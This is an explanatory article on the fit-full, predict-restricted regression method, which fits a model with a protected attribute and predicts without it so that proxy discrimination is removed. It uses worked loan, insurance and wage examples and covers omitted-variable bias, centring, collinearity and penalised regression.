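# Fitting with protected attributes and predicting without them: how the method removes their influence, and when it changes anything

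## Why leaving out a protected attribute does not remove its influence

Lenders, insurers, hospitals and courts use statistical models to predict which loans will default, what a policyholder will claim, who has a disease and who will miss a court date. Some facts about a person, such as race or sex, should not influence these predictions, and are called protected attributes. The usual precaution is to leave them out of the model's inputs, and in some fields this is nearly universal. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) lists eight criminal-justice tools as the most common. None of them uses race as an input, but all eight use some measure of past crime, which in the United States almost certainly correlates with race.

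When a model leaves out a protected attribute, variables correlated with that attribute can still carry its influence into the predictions. Fitting with the attribute and predicting without it is a method for keeping that influence out. The analyst includes the attribute when estimating the model, so that its effect is estimated separately, and then predicts from the other variables alone.

### Regression and its variables

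Regression estimates how an outcome varies with other recorded facts, called covariates. For a bank, the outcome might be default on a loan, and the covariates might be the applicant's education and credit history. A linear regression gives each covariate a weight, called its coefficient, and predicts the outcome by adding up the weighted covariates and a constant. Fitting picks the coefficients and constant that bring these predictions closest to the outcomes in past data. Each coefficient is the difference in predicted outcome between people who differ by one unit in that covariate and match on all the others in the model. Removing one covariate therefore generally changes the coefficients of the rest.

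In *Impartial Predictive Modeling*, Johnson, Foster and Stine (2016) sort a bank's variables into three kinds. Race and gender are protected attributes. Education and credit history are legitimate covariates, which the bank may use in full, including any differences between groups. An applicant's address is the standard example of a suspect covariate. It may help predict repayment, but differences in where groups live may come from discrimination. This classification rests on law, social science and ethics. A regression cannot produce it, and the method takes it as given.

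An address can stand in for race. In the 1930s, maps of American cities coloured neighbourhoods by lending risk. Banks that refused loans in the areas marked red, a practice that became known as redlining, turned away mainly Black, inner-city borrowers without having to ask about race. A regression that uses address can reproduce this pattern even if nobody intends it to.

### How the influence comes back

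Johnson and colleagues show the mechanism with 1,000 invented loans. Each borrower belongs to group A or group B, and the only covariate is education, which is either low or high. Group A makes up three quarters of the 600 borrowers with low education and one quarter of the 400 with high education. Among borrowers with low education, 50 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B default. Among those with high education, the rates are 20 and 10 percent. The default rate is therefore 30 percentage points higher for low education than for high education within either group, and 10 points higher for group A than for group B at either level of education.

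A full model, which the bank fits on both the covariates and the protected attribute and which uses both to predict, reproduces these figures. Its 10-point difference between A and B at equal education is called the direct effect of group membership. Here "direct effect" means a pattern in the predictions, which need not be causal. Johnson and colleagues assume that group membership would add no information if the bank knew everything relevant about a borrower, and that an effect like these 10 points reflects legitimate facts missing from the bank's records.

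Refitting the model without group membership gives an unaware model, which can only compare the two levels of education. Their default rates are 47.5 and 12.5 percent, which are 35 points apart instead of 30. The additional 5 points come from group membership. Group A's share is 50 percentage points larger among low-education borrowers than among high-education ones, and members of A default 10 points more often than other borrowers with the same education, which adds half of 10 points to the gap. This is the proxy effect, the part of a covariate's weight in the unaware model that comes from its association with the protected attribute. It raises the predicted risk of everyone with low education, whichever group they belong to, but most of them belong to A. Members of A with high education benefit, since the same error lowers their predicted risk.

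A covariate can also get all of its weight from its correlation with the protected attribute. In *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) imagine clerks who set interest rates by salary and race, without looking at zip code. In their example, zip code is correlated with race, but salary is not. A model trained on the clerks' decisions without race gives zip code a weight proportional to that correlation, which results in redlining.

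Most covariates carry some information about the outcome and some about the protected attribute. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) contrasts two that a health insurer might record. A policyholder's native language can correlate strongly with race but have little bearing on claims, so in a pricing model it would mostly act as a proxy for race. Diabetes predicts medical costs in its own right and may also be more common in some ethnic groups, so deleting it from the model would remove information about costs along with the proxy effect.

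Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, points out that correlation with a protected attribute is a poor way to identify a troublesome proxy. A genetic test for sickle haemoglobin correlates with race, yet it would be odd to call the test a stand-in for race when a model uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia. Tschantz distinguishes being able to stand in for an attribute, as this test can, from substitution, where a model relies on the proxy because the attribute itself is not used. The proxy effect in the loan data measures the size of this substitution.

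Yang and Dobbie stress that the formula linking the coefficients with and without the attribute is arithmetic, and holds whether or not either set has a causal meaning. Leaving out the attribute can raise or lower the other coefficients. If women claim more than men but smoke less, a price fitted without gender will understate the cost of smoking, because the smokers in the data are mostly men, whose claims are otherwise lower.

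### The remedy and its alternatives

A regression does its work at two separate moments, which Yang and Dobbie call the estimation step and the prediction step. The remedy treats the attribute differently in each:

1. In the estimation step, the analyst fits the full model. Education gets its 30 points and group membership its 10, and neither absorbs part of the other.
2. In the prediction step, the analyst gives every applicant the same value for the attribute, whatever the applicant's group. That can be one common value, or an average over fixed shares of each group, the reference distribution.

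A short name for the procedure is fit-full, predict-restricted. In the loan data, group A makes up 55 percent of all borrowers, so the prediction is 0.55 × 50 + 0.45 × 40 = 45.5 percent for low education and 15.5 percent for high education. The difference is again 30 points.

The unaware model also averages over the groups, as Lindholm and colleagues observe of such models in general, but it uses different shares for different people. It gives group A a weight of 75 percent for applicants with low education and 25 percent for those with high education. These shares are in effect a guess at each applicant's group from their education. Using the same shares for everyone removes this guess. The table shows each model's predictions for the loan data as percentages, and the group gap (the average prediction for A minus the average for B) in percentage points.

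| Model | Low education, A | Low education, B | High education, A | High education, B | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 50 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 25 |
| Unaware model | 47.5 | 47.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 17 |
| Fit-full, predict-restricted | 45.5 | 45.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 15 |

The full model fits the past data most closely, but it gives different predictions to two applicants from different groups who have the same education. The unaware model gives them the same prediction but overweights education. A bank could instead delete every variable that correlates with the attribute, which would remove both the direct effect and the proxy effect. Yang and Dobbie argue that nearly every input correlates with race, so little would remain to predict with. In the loan data, no inputs would remain, and the prediction for every borrower would be the overall default rate of 33.5 percent.

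### Origins and other names

The calculation is older than its use for fairness. *Reverse Regression and Salary Discrimination* (Goldberger, 1984) reviews a dispute among economists and statisticians in the early 1980s over how to measure pay discrimination. Researchers usually regressed salary on qualifications and gender, and took the gender coefficient as the premium paid to men. Critics proposed asking instead whether men are less qualified than women who earn the same. To combine several qualifications into a single score, they added up the qualification terms from the salary regression, leaving out the gender term. They then regressed that score on salary and gender.

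In one study that Goldberger discusses, of 274 employees of a Chicago bank, direct regression showed men overpaid by about 16 percent and reverse regression by about 3 percent. An intermediate step in reverse regression predicts salary from qualifications alone, using weights estimated with gender in the model. Fit-full, predict-restricted now uses that score as its prediction, but its original purpose was to detect discrimination in existing salaries. Johnson and colleagues, who credit Goldberger for the estimate, add that the reverse-regression literature never justified it as fair.

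Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, applied the idea to models that assign prices or eligibility. They proposed a way to eliminate proxy effects while keeping more predictive accuracy than a ban on contentious variables such as zip codes would. They tested it on data from an American programme for people claiming unemployment benefits. Lindholm and colleagues later described the procedure as essentially the same as their own.

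*Fairness-aware machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2017) argued that the attribute has to stay in the training data even though the final model should not use it. Without it, the analyst cannot work out how much of an observed inequality the legitimate covariates justify. Žliobaitė advised fitting the regression with the attribute and then replacing the attribute's term with a constant. Lawyers consulted on the question wanted the attribute removed altogether. Johnson and colleagues had already defined the same estimate for legitimate covariates, and their main addition was a separate treatment for suspect covariates.

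Lindholm and colleagues applied the procedure to insurance, with a definition that works for any statistical model. In their invented portfolio, women make up 85 percent of smokers and 30 percent of non-smokers, and women claim more often than men. Under a price that ignores gender, smokers pay for 5.3 more claims per 100 policyholders than non-smokers. When gender is averaged out using fixed shares, the difference is 1.6, so about 70 percent of the apparent effect of smoking was an effect of gender. In the loan data, that share was one seventh. Actuaries still work with the result. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) also finds indirect discrimination through smoking status in a premium fitted without gender, and *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) compares its new premium with Lindholm and colleagues' premium.

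Researchers in several fields developed the method separately, so it has several names. Johnson and colleagues call the prediction an "impartial estimate". Yang and Dobbie, writing for lawyers, call their version the "colorblinding-inputs" algorithm. Lindholm and colleagues call it the "discrimination-free price" and contrast it with the full model's "best-estimate price" and with the "unawareness price". Grabowicz and colleagues call it a "marginal interventional mixture", where "marginal" means the reference distribution is each group's share of the population; a related version in *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* (2019) optimises those shares instead.

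These procedures are closely related but not always identical. In a linear model where the attribute shifts the prediction by a fixed amount, their predictions differ by at most a constant, so they rank people in the same order. In other models, the choice of reference distribution can matter more.

### Group averages can still differ

The method can leave the groups with different average predictions. In the loan data, a gap of 15 points remains, only 2 points less than in the unaware model. This is because members of A more often have low education, and the bank treats education, including group differences in it, as a legitimate basis for prediction. A wide gap also remains in Yang and Dobbie's invented example of 100 defendants, where prior criminal history is the only covariate. The average predicted risk of missing a court date is 80 percent for Black defendants and 20 percent for white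 defendants in the full model, and 67 and 32 percent in the unaware model. Removing the proxy effect as well brings the averages to 64 and 37 percent.

Other standards of equality between groups can fail too. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) built an example in which a price free of proxy discrimination violates all three of the most popular criteria for fairness between groups, and said they found this puzzling. The loan data make it less puzzling for a criterion that demands equal averages, because the method removes what the model infers about a person's group but keeps any differences between groups that follow from their legitimate covariates.

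Someone who believes that discrimination caused the difference in education will not accept the remaining 15-point gap. For that case, Johnson and colleagues class education as suspect and remove its group differences before predicting. The group gap then falls to zero, but two applicants from different groups with the same education again get different predictions.

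## Fitting with the attribute and predicting without it in a linear model

With one legitimate covariate x and one protected attribute s, the full model predicts the outcome y with the equation

y = a + bx + cs

Analysts usually find the constant a and the coefficients b and c by ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual outcomes. To predict, they keep b and replace cs with the same number for everyone. Additional covariates add terms that work like bx.

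### The procedure

1. **Code the attribute.** Turn group membership into a number, for example 1 for group A and 0 for group B.
2. **Centre it.** Subtract the column's average. If 55 percent of the people in the data belong to A, members of A get 0.45 and members of B get −0.55, and the new average is zero.
3. **Fit the full model** on the covariates and the centred attribute.
4. **Keep the constant and the covariate coefficients.**
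5. **Hold the attribute at its mean.** After centring, the mean is zero, so the attribute's term drops out.
6. **Predict** from a + bx for everyone.

Only the first three steps use the attribute. A bank that has fitted the model can score new applicants without asking for their group.

### The loan example from the raw counts

Johnson and colleagues divide their 1,000 invented borrowers as follows. Their table's header labels the covariate "income", but they treat it as education in the text.

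| | Low education, A | Low education, B | High education, A | High education, B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulted | 225 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 335 |
| Repaid | 225 | 90 | 80 | 270 | 665 |
| Borrowers | 450 | 150 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Default rate | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.335 |

Let x be 0 for low and 1 for high education, and let s be 1 for group A and 0 for group B. Least squares then gives

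default = 0.40 − 0.30x + 0.10s

These three numbers reproduce all four default rates exactly because the difference between the groups is 10 points at both levels of education. Real data would rarely fit exactly. Analysts often prefer logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes such as default, but Johnson and colleagues note that a linear regression gives accurate probabilities in this example.

Group A has 550 members, so the mean of s is 0.55. Centring moves 0.10 × 0.55 = 0.055 from the attribute's term into the constant:

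default = 0.455 − 0.30x + 0.10(s − 0.55)

Without the last term, the prediction is 0.455 for low education and 0.155 for high education.

The unaware model, which pools the two groups, predicts a default risk of 0.475 for borrowers with low education (285 defaults among 600) and 0.125 for those with high education (50 among 400). By comparison, fit-full, predict-restricted lowers the predicted risk by 2 percentage points for low education and raises it by 3 for high education. This moves 12 expected defaults from the low-education category to the high-education one, so both models predict 335 defaults in total.

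The prediction also equals the average outcome plus b times the difference between the person's x and the average x, which gives a quick way to check it. The average x in the loan data is 0.4, so the prediction for low education (x = 0) is 0.335 − 0.30 × (0 − 0.4) = 0.455.

### Why the attribute has to be centred

An analyst who skips the centring and deletes the term 0.10s sets s to 0 for everyone, which treats every borrower as a member of group B. The predictions become 0.40 and 0.10, with an average of 0.28. If the analyst had coded B as 1 and A as 0, the same deletion would treat everyone as a member of A, and the average would be 0.38. The true default rate is 0.335.

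The problem arises because different coefficients can give the same predictions. *A Note on Coding and Standardization of Categorical Variables* (2018) explains that a regression with a constant and a separate coefficient for every group has no unique solution. For instance, adding 5 points to the constant and subtracting 5 from every group's coefficient leaves all predictions unchanged. The analyst has to impose a rule that fixes the coefficients. Common rules set one group's coefficient to zero, making it the reference group, or require the coefficients to add up to zero. *Facilitating heterogeneous effect estimation via statistically efficient categorical modifiers* (2024) recommends requiring the coefficients, each weighted by its group's share of the data, to add up to zero. In the linear model here, that is the same as centring.

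The full model's predictions are identical under all of these rules. They differ once the analyst deletes the group coefficients, as the table shows for the loan data, in percent:

| Rule for the group coefficients | Coefficient of A | Coefficient of B | Prediction, low education | Prediction, high education | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is the reference group | 10 | 0 | 40 | 10 | 28 |
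| A is the reference group | 0 | −10 | 50 | 20 | 38 |
| Coefficients add up to zero | 5 | −5 | 45 | 15 | 33 |
| Coefficients weighted by group share add up to zero | 4.5 | −5.5 | 45.5 | 15.5 | 33.5 |

The gap between low and high education is 30 points in every row, so the choice does not affect how the bank ranks its applicants, but it does affect any decision that depends on the level of risk. For example, a bank that lends only when the predicted risk is below 12 percent would accept applicants with high education in the first row and reject them in the other three.

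Žliobaitė connects the constant to a view about where the inequality came from. In an invented society, monthly pay is 1,000 plus 100 for each year of education, and immigrants receive 500 less than natives. A regression without ethnicity, fitted to five immigrants and five natives, gives 602 plus 128 per year of education. It underpays people with little education, most of whom are immigrants. The full model recovers the true 100 per year, and the analyst must then choose a constant to replace the ethnicity term:

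- Replacing it with 0 assumes that natives' pay is correct and immigrants are underpaid. The recommended salary is 1,000 plus 100 per year.
- Replacing it with −500 assumes that immigrants' pay is correct and natives receive a bonus. The base falls to 500.
- Replacing it with the attribute's mean times its coefficient, here −250, gives a base of 750 and leaves the average salary at 1,280.

Žliobaitė suggests the last option, reasoning that the majority's pay is probably correct, and adds that it also works for numeric attributes such as age. The majority argument is weak when the groups are equal in size, as in this example. Preserving the average is a better reason to use the mean, at least for a lender or insurer whose predictions have to add up to its actual losses. An employer that wants to correct past underpayment might reasonably choose the first option and accept a higher wage bill.

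### Where the covariate's coefficient comes from

The full model gives education a different coefficient from the unaware model because it uses only part of the variation in education. The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, which *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) traces back to the statistician Udny Yule in 1907, identifies that part. It shows that two smaller regressions give the same coefficient as the full model:

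1. Regress the covariate on the attribute and any other covariates, and keep the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted values.
2. Regress the outcome on those residuals.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that the analyst may also replace the outcome with its own residuals, but only the covariate must be replaced.

In the loan data, the first regression predicts each borrower's education as the average for their group. In group A, 100 of the 550 borrowers have high education, an average of 0.18, and in group B, 300 of the 450 do, an average of 0.67. A borrower with high education therefore has a residual of 0.82 in group A and 0.33 in group B. Regressing default on the residuals gives −0.30, the coefficient in the full model, which comes entirely from comparing borrowers with others in their own group.

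The unaware model's coefficient also depends on the difference between the groups. The default rate is 24.5 points higher in A than in B, and the share with high education is 48.5 points lower. If education explained the entire difference in default, high education would have to reduce default by about 51 points. Within each group, it reduces default by only 30. Differences within the groups make up 76 percent of the variation in education, and differences between them make up the other 24 percent. The unaware model's coefficient is the average of the two effects weighted by these shares, 0.76 × 30 + 0.24 × 51, or about 35 points.

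Johnson and colleagues similarly divide the attribute itself into a "shared" part that the covariates can predict and a "unique" part that they cannot. The unaware model still contains the shared part, as an implicit estimate of each borrower's group. Deleting the attribute before fitting therefore removes only the unique part, whereas the fit-full, predict-restricted method removes both.

The theorem is a fact of linear algebra, so it holds however the data arose, but it does not make b the causal effect of education. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) makes a related point about the phrase "with other conditions remaining the same". In a regression, the phrase refers to a calculation with residuals, and nobody has held the other conditions fixed.

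The bank uses the residuals only to estimate b. If it also predicted from them, it would judge each applicant's education relative to the average for the applicant's group, which is how Johnson and colleagues treat suspect covariates. To treat education as a legitimate covariate, the bank multiplies b by the applicant's education as recorded.

### Several attributes and their combinations

A lender may need to remove the influence of both race and sex. Each attribute needs one column fewer than it has categories, so if the data record race in five categories and sex in two, the full model has four columns for race and one for sex. The analyst centres all five columns and drops their terms when predicting.

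This version assumes that the difference between men and women is the same in every racial group. If the difference varies, the five columns leave some of the gap between, say, Black women and other borrowers unexplained, and covariates that correlate with being a Black woman can absorb it. The analyst can avoid this by treating each combination of race and sex as its own group, which makes ten groups and nine columns. Johnson and colleagues classify combinations of protected attributes as protected, so these columns also drop out of the prediction. Products of a protected attribute and a legitimate covariate, which let the coefficient on education, for example, differ between groups, raise a separate question about averaging.

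The product of a centred race column and a centred sex column has an average of zero only if race and sex are uncorrelated in the data. The analyst should therefore centre the product as well, so that dropping its term doesn't shift the average prediction.

Finer groups remove more of the attributes' influence but leave less data for estimating the covariates' coefficients. Someone who is the only member of a group doesn't affect the coefficient of education, because the group has no one to compare them with. Numeric attributes involve a similar trade-off. A single term for age removes only a straight-line relationship. If default is highest among the young and the old, the covariates' coefficients can still pick up the rest of age's effect unless the analyst adds age squared or uses age bands.

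### Collinearity and unstable coefficients

The more closely a covariate follows the attribute, the less variation remains for estimating the covariate's coefficient. Statisticians call a strong linear relationship between predictors collinearity. If R² is the share of the covariate's variation that the other predictors explain, the variance of its estimated coefficient is proportional to 1/(1 − R²). In the loan data, group membership explains 24 percent of the variation in education. That makes the standard error, the usual measure of a coefficient's uncertainty, about 15 percent larger than if education and group were unrelated. If group membership explained 95 percent of the variation, the standard error would be about 4.5 times as large as if they were unrelated.

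In ordinary prediction, collinearity often does little harm because the errors in the coefficients offset each other. Suppose chance lowers the estimated effect of education from 30 to 26 points. The group coefficient will then tend to rise from 10 to about 12, and the full model's predictions will change little on average within each group. Fit-full, predict-restricted drops the group term, so nothing offsets the error in the education coefficient. Collinearity between two legitimate covariates is less of a problem because both stay in the prediction.

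If all members of A had low education and all members of B had high education, the data could not separate the two effects. Statistical software often drops one of the columns in such a case. If it drops the attribute, the analyst ends up with the unaware model. The analyst can catch this by checking that every attribute column has an estimated coefficient. To separate the effects, the bank would need borrowers whose education is unusual for their group, because a larger sample of the same kind would not help.

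If the analyst regresses the outcome's residuals on the covariates' residuals instead of fitting the full model, the software does not count the attribute's coefficients among those it has estimated, so its conventional standard errors come out slightly too small. *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* gives the correction and proves that one common kind of robust standard error, which allows the size of the errors to vary between people, needs none. The correction is negligible for one attribute and 1,000 borrowers, but it grows with the number of groups.

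### Penalised regression

Models with many covariates often use penalised regression, which keeps coefficients smaller. It fits past data slightly worse but usually predicts new cases better. Ridge regression penalises the square of each coefficient, which shrinks them all towards zero. The lasso penalises their absolute size and can set some to exactly zero. Either penalty can undo the method if it applies to the protected attribute's coefficient.

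Suppose the bank penalises only the group coefficient when it fits the loan data. If the penalty halves that coefficient from 10 to 5 points, the best-fitting gap between low and high education grows from 30 to 32.5 points, and half of the proxy effect returns. If the penalty reduces the group coefficient to zero, the gap is 35 points, the same as in the unaware model. *Shrinkage-Based Regressions with Many Related Treatments* (2025) shows more generally that in ridge regression, as the penalty on some coefficients grows, an unpenalised coefficient approaches the value it would have if the penalised variables were left out of the model.

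Hahn, Carvalho and colleagues (2016), in *Regularization and confounding in linear regression for treatment effect estimation*, measured the same problem in a different setting. They estimated the effect of a treatment while shrinking the coefficients of the control variables. The treatment corresponds here to a legitimate covariate, and a control variable to the protected attribute. In their first simulation, the treatment had a true effect of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.7 with one of 51 possible controls. Over 1,000 simulated data sets, ordinary least squares was almost exactly right on average, while shrinkage overestimated the effect by 0.048. This was about two thirds of the 0.07 error that leaving out the correlated control would have caused. In a second simulation, with seven controls correlated with the treatment, the average error from shrinkage was 0.082.

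Their formula for the error under a ridge penalty depends on the effects of the controls and on how well the treatment predicts them, but not on the treatment's own effect. An address that has no bearing on repayment could therefore get a weight simply because the bank applied the penalty to race's coefficient.

The lasso adds another risk because it typically selects only one variable from a group of correlated ones (Ahrens, Hansen and Schaffer, 2019, *lassopack*). If race and zip code are both candidates, it may keep zip code and discard race. The resulting model behaves like an unaware one, even though the code specifies a full model.

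The solution is to leave the attribute's coefficients unpenalised, including those for combinations of attributes. Yamada (2017), in *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem for the lasso and the ridge regression*, proved that the theorem then still holds for both methods. The covariates' coefficients are the same as if the analyst had first regressed the outcome and the covariates on the attribute, then fitted the penalised regression to the residuals. They therefore again come only from differences within groups.

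In Ahrens and colleagues' programs for the statistics package Stata, the option "notpen" exempts chosen variables from the penalty, and "partial" removes their influence beforehand. The two options are equivalent in theory, so comparing their results is a simple check for numerical problems. After using "partial", the analyst should still predict from the covariates as recorded and set the constant using the averages of the outcome and the covariates.

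The bank can still penalise the legitimate covariates. If a penalty shrinks the effect of education from 30 to 24 points, the unpenalised group coefficient rises from 10 to about 13 points, and the prediction step discards that coefficient. Education then gets too little weight, which reduces accuracy somewhat, but it does not act as a proxy for group membership.

Some fairness methods deliberately penalise the attribute. *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty* (2021) describes an approach that first replaces all the covariates with their residuals after regression on the attribute, then limits how much of the explained variation in the outcome may come from the attribute. Because the residuals are uncorrelated with the attribute, shrinking its coefficient cannot shift its effect onto them. When the limit is zero, the groups receive the same average prediction, so this approach also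 removes the group differences due to legitimate covariates, which fit-full, predict-restricted keeps.

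## When the result equals a model that never saw the attribute

The fit-full, predict-restricted method needs data on people's group membership, which many lenders and insurers do not collect. Collecting it is worthwhile only if the method's predictions differ from those of the unaware model. Sometimes they are the same, and a few short formulas give the conditions under which this happens and how much the predictions differ otherwise.

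### The omitted-variable identity

In a linear model, the coefficients with and without the attribute differ by an exact amount. To find it, take the full model and a second regression that predicts the attribute from the covariate:

y = a + bx + cs + e

s = g + dx + v

Here e and v are residuals, and least squares makes both of them uncorrelated with x. Replacing s in the first equation with the right-hand side of the second gives

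y = (a + cg) + (b + cd)x + (cv + e)

The last bracket averages zero and is uncorrelated with x, so the rest is the least-squares line for y on x alone, which is the unaware model. Its coefficient is b + cd, where b is the full model's coefficient on x, c is the direct effect, and d is the slope of s on x. The product cd is the proxy effect, which economists call omitted-variable bias.

In the loan data, g is 0.75 (the share of low-education borrowers who are in A) and d is −0.50 (the change in that share from low to high education). The unaware coefficient is −0.30 + 0.10 × (−0.50) = −0.35, and the constant is 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.475. The identity also explains the salaries in Žliobaitė's invented society, where the share of immigrants falls by 5.6 percentage points with each additional year of education. Multiplying −0.056 by the ethnicity coefficient of −500 gives 28, the amount by which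 the unaware model overvalues a year of education.

With several covariates, each covariate's d is its coefficient in a regression of the attribute on all of them. This can be very different from its correlation with the attribute. Suppose income has a correlation of 0.6 with group membership and 0.5 with savings, and savings are uncorrelated with group membership. Measured in standard deviations, d is then 0.8 for income and −0.4 for savings. Average savings are the same in both groups, but they differ between groups among people with the same income, so leaving out group membership changes the coefficient of savings too.

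Regulators have used the identity to look for proxies. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) describes a draft rule from Colorado's insurance regulator under which insurers fit a model with and without race. The regulator treats a shift in a non-traditional variable's coefficient between the two models as evidence that the variable may contribute to unfair discrimination. In the example above, the rule would flag savings as well as income. The US Federal Trade Commission made a similar comparison in 2007 to study credit-based scores in car insurance.

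An auditor must also judge whether a shift is larger than chance would produce. Huang and Hooker studied quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers for one standard driver in 923 zip codes. They added an indicator for zip codes where at least half the residents are not white, and measured how much this changed the coefficient of local insurance losses. Under the standard test, which treats the two estimates as independent, the shift was not significant at any insurer. But both regressions use the same prices, so their errors largely cancel when one coefficient is subtracted from the other. After correcting for this, Huang and Hooker found a significant shift at all 34 insurers. At 16, it exceeded 10 percent of the coefficient, the minimum they had set for a meaningful change. Their indicator describes neighbourhoods, so the test cannot show whether race affects the prices of individual drivers.

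### When two linear models agree

If the analyst holds the attribute at its mean, the unaware prediction minus the fit-full, predict-restricted prediction is

c × (predicted s − average s)

where "predicted s" is the attribute as predicted from the covariates, g + dx.

This difference is zero for everyone if the attribute has no direct effect, however strongly it correlates with the covariates. In an extreme example from Lindholm and colleagues, a hypothetical insurer uses two covariates, which have correlations of 0.1 and 0.9 with the protected attribute and together explain 82 percent of its variation. Average claims depend only on the first covariate. The full model, the unaware model and the fit-full, predict-restricted method all give the same price, because guessing the attribute from the covariates would not improve the insurer's estimate of average claims.

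The difference is also zero if the covariates have no linear association with the attribute, however large the direct effect. The covariates can meet this condition and still be related to the attribute. Suppose group A makes up 60 percent of borrowers with low education, 40 percent of those with medium and 60 percent of those with high, and that the low and high categories are the same size. A straight line through these shares is flat, so the two models agree if they are linear in education, but they would differ if they estimated a separate risk for each level.

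The contributions of several protected attributes can cancel out. In the loan data, group membership lowers the unaware model's coefficient of education by 5 points. Suppose the default rate is also 20 points higher for men than for women of the same group and education, and the share of men is 25 points higher among borrowers with high education. Sex then raises the coefficient by 0.25 × 20 = 5 points, so the unaware model gives education the correct weight by coincidence.

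Some of these conditions are more reliable than others when the population changes. If the attribute has no direct effect, the models agree however the attribute is associated with the covariates. Lindholm and colleagues point out that this association may be positive at one insurer and negative at another. If an insurer's models agree only because its covariates are unrelated to gender, they could therefore stop agreeing when it enters a new market. The same could happen to a bank whose models agree only because two effects cancel.

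In real data, the estimated direct effect is almost never exactly zero, and a statistically insignificant effect may still be large enough to matter. Calculating how far apart the two models' predictions could be is more useful than a significance test. If the plausible range for the direct effect is −1 to 3 points, and the predicted share of group A is never more than 30 percentage points from its average, the predictions differ by at most 3 × 0.30 = 0.9 points for any applicant.

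### The condition for other models

A similar formula holds for non-linear models if the analyst averages the full model's predictions over each group's share of the population. Write f(x, 1) and f(x, 0) for the full model's predictions for members of A and B with covariates x. Write P(s=1 | x) for A's share among people with those covariates, and P(s=1) for its share of the whole population. Since the unaware model uses the shares at x as weights and fit-full, predict-restricted uses the population shares, the unaware prediction minus the restricted one is

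[f(x, 1) − f(x, 0)] × [P(s=1 | x) − P(s=1)]

In the loan data, this is 0.10 × (0.75 − 0.55) = 0.02 for low education and 0.10 × (0.25 − 0.55) = −0.03 for high education.

The models agree at a given x if either bracket is zero there. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* gives the sufficient condition that the outcome is independent of the attribute among people with the same covariates. The formula requires only that the average outcome among these people be the same for each group, so one group's claims could vary more than the other's without affecting the result.

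The two brackets can also be zero at different education levels. For example, if three education levels are of equal size and A's share is 55 percent in the lowest, 70 percent in the middle and 40 percent in the highest, its overall share is 55 percent. If the groups default at different rates only in the lowest level, the two models agree for every borrower, even though group membership predicts default and is related to education.

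The difference is a product, so auditing either bracket alone can mislead. Huang and Hooker describe a test that trains a classifier to predict the protected attribute from the other variables. If it predicts well, those variables could act as proxies, but the test does not measure how much they do in a particular pricing model. Lindholm and colleagues' insurer would fail this test badly even though its prices contain no proxy effect.

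The formula assumes that each group is weighted by its share of the population. With other weights, the predictions can differ from the unaware model's even when the attribute and the covariates are unrelated. If education and group membership were independent in the loan data, the unaware model would in effect give group A a weight of 55 percent for everyone. A bank that weighted the groups equally would predict a default risk half a percentage point lower.

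The equality also assumes that both models estimate average outcomes accurately. Two machine-learning models trained separately will differ somewhat by chance. Retraining the unaware model on a fresh sample of the same data shows how much of the difference is due to chance.

### The effect on the group gap

In the linear case, the effect on the group gap follows from the difference in predictions. That difference is c times the predicted value of s, minus a constant, so the two gaps differ by c times the gap in predicted s. For an attribute with two groups coded 1 and 0, the average predicted s is higher in group 1 than in group 0 by exactly R², the share of the variation in s that the covariates explain linearly. Therefore

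unaware gap = restricted gap + c × R²

In the loan data, the average predicted share of A is 0.66 for members of A and 0.42 for members of B, a difference of 0.24, which is also R². The restricted gap is 14.5 points and the direct effect is 10 points, so the unaware gap is 14.5 + 10 × 0.24, or 17.0 points after rounding.

Elder, Goddeeris and Haider (2009), in *Unexplained Gaps and Oaxaca-Blinder Decompositions*, proved an equivalent result while studying pay gaps. Economists often divide a pay gap into a part that workers' characteristics explain and a part they do not. Leaving the group indicator out of the regression multiplies the unexplained part by 1 − R², and the explained part grows by the difference. The result is exact in any sample, with any number of covariates, whether or not the linear model is correct.

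They illustrated it with US survey data on full-time workers. The covariates are age, education and occupation, plus race for the comparison of men and women. The table shows their figures converted to gaps between average predictions. The gaps and direct effects are differences in log wages multiplied by 100, so they are roughly percentages.

| Comparison | Direct effect | R² | Restricted gap | Unaware gap |
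|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men minus women, 1985 | 36.1 | 0.238 | 1.1 | 9.6 |
| Men minus women, 2001 | 29.4 | 0.208 | −0.9 | 5.2 |
| White men minus black men, 1985 | 13.1 | 0.034 | 12.3 | 12.7 |
| White men minus black men, 2001 | 10.8 | 0.028 | 10.8 | 11.1 |

With weights from the full model, women's characteristics in 2001 predict slightly higher pay than men's. The unaware model instead predicts about 5 percent more for men, because it gives too much weight to characteristics that are more common among men. For white and black men, the covariates barely predict race, so the choice of model hardly changes the predicted pay gap, even though race has a direct effect on pay of more than 10 percent.

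The full model's gap includes the entire direct effect, the restricted gap includes none of it, and the unaware gap includes the fraction R². Adding covariates to a linear model never lowers R², so an unaware model with hundreds of variables may retain most of any remaining direct effect. But better covariates can make the direct effect itself smaller.

Removing the proxy effect can also widen the group gap. If members of A defaulted 10 points *less* often than members of B with the same education, the restricted gap in the loan data would still be 14.5 points, but the unaware gap would be only 12.1, because the unaware model's use of education would partly reflect A's lower risk. A lender who only wanted a smaller gap would then prefer the unaware model.

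### Scores, rankings and decisions

Models with different predictions can still lead to the same decisions. With a single covariate, both models rank people in the same order as long as its coefficient has the same sign in each. The coefficients in the loan data are −0.30 and −0.35, so both models rank borrowers with high education as safer. If the bank has money for 400 loans, it lends to the same 400 people under either model.

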